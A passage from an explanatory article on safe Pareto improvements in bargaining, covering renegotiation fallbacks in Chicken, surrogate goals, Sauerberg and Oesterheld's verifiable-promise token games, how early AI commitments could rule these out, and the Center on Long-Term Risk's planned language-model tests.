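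In Chicken, the fallback gives each driver −1, the same as yielding to a driver who dares. If the fallback instead replaced a crash with both drivers yielding, each would get −0.5. A stubborn driver would then get 0 if the other gave way and −0.5 if the other was stubborn too. Giving way to a stubborn driver would still get him −1, so he would have no reason to do it.

With the fallback at −1, a stubborn driver who meets another stubborn driver gets the same as he would have got by giving way. This weakens the temptation to demand more but does not remove it, because without renegotiation he would have lost 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the 2024 program offers its fallback too freely and needs a condition that excludes agents who demand more because of it. Its agenda describes the repair as apparently straightforward but not yet confirmed formally.

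The 2024 proof also assumes that agents commit independently. If Ann can broadcast her commitment before Bob makes his, she may be able to influence his choice. Unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the main argument survives, though its researchers say they still need to check this.

### A gap in the justification

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the case for these methods. A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off than they would be under a certain range of original strategies, but this doesn't show that an agent should prefer it to a strategy outside that range.

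In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, for example, people by default tell their representatives to pursue their true interests. Suppose Ann expects 35 from this instruction and 44 from the softened version of it. She could also tell her representative never to accept less than 60. If she thinks Bob's side will give in with probability 0.8, and she gets 0 otherwise, she expects 0.8 × 60 = 48. This is more than 44, so the softened version's advantage over the default is not enough reason for her to choose it.

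One response is to look for changes that improve on *any* original strategy, including the tough one, as renegotiation is meant to do. If Ann adds renegotiation to her tough instruction, and a failed negotiation gives her 30 instead of 0, she expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54. That closes the gap in her own comparison, but Bob still has to be willing to take part.

Another response is to adopt a surrogate goal first and choose tough or mild instructions afterwards. An agent that cares about the surrogate goal would then have something to lose when it chose the instructions.

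### Promises that others can check afterwards

Most of these methods require someone to look inside a program or a representative's mind. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check later by watching what the players do. Courts or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce such promises.

In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can send its navy or just announce a claim, and it can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part. Claiming the whole seaway is a mistake if the other country claims only the disputed part, so by default both claim only that part.

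| | Default result | Result with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **One sends its navy, the other announces** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Both send their navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Suppose each country expects to get about 5. No division can give both that much, because the highest possible total is 7. They can instead agree to play a *token game*, in which each writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper and both turn their papers over at the same time. The countries have promised to act in a particular way for each result, and the papers have no other effect.

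For example, if only the first country has written "navy", the two countries draw lots. With probability 2/3, the first sends its navy to claim the whole seaway and the second only announces a claim to the whole, so the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. With probability 1/3, they swap roles. On average, the first country gets 5, the same as by default, and the second gets 2 instead of 0.

Each payoff in the right-hand column is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2. For two navies, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5, but their formula yields −4, which the countries can reach with an even chance of war or joint control. Because the choices have the same relative value as before, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each country will write down what it would otherwise have done. If so, neither country expects a lower payoff than before, whatever it expected then.

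But only the average improves. A country that would have won 5 outright now has a 1 in 3 chance of getting −1, and must keep its promise if that happens.

Token games can't help Ann and Bob in Chicken. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games like this one, no such improvement exists if two or more of the default results are efficient. In Chicken, the results (0, −1) and (−1, 0) are both efficient, so the token game would have to leave them unchanged. But a rule that multiplies by one constant and adds another can't leave both 0 and −1 unchanged without also leaving −10 unchanged, so the crash would be as bad as before.

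If both drivers could credibly reveal what they would have done, they could promise to act differently only if those choices would have led to a crash. This is close to renegotiation, and it requires much more transparency than a promise about visible actions.

### How early choices could remove these options

An agent that has bound itself unconditionally to a demand can't add a fallback afterwards. Ann, for example, can't renegotiate after she has thrown her steering wheel out of the car. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI developers, or early AI systems, could make similar mistakes without noticing.

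One of its examples is a rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution, since the system might adopt bad values. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent further destruction. An exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached would allow it to adopt one. A probe that can't receive messages would have the same problem if its builders forbade every change to its goals.

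The order of decisions can also matter. If Ann sets her demands before she hands over to the system that cares about pallets, she knows that only pallets will burn if the negotiation fails, so she may push harder. Bob then has less reason to cooperate. If the system sets the demands, it will be as cautious about the pallets as Ann would have been about the warehouse.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but it wants to reduce the chance that they can't or won't. It also warns that teaching models to avoid early commitments could delay some commitments that would make these improvements possible.

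### Tests of language models

The 2026 agenda proposes testing whether current language models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fail to suggest such improvements when they are clearly advisable. Other tests would check whether models understand the definition of a safe Pareto improvement and whether they look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents.

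According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has posted a brief report on its first tests and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements, but very limited capacity is holding the work back. The update gives no failure rates or comparisons between models. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for further tests and a rough standard for which failures count as unambiguous.

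The researchers used current models as research assistants, and their impression is that the models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with a lot of background material, though they can help with some tasks. This is only weak evidence of how the models would bargain.

The tests look for clear mistakes, which the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. Finding one would show that a model can endorse a harmful commitment in that setting, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. The group also says it is unclear how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones.
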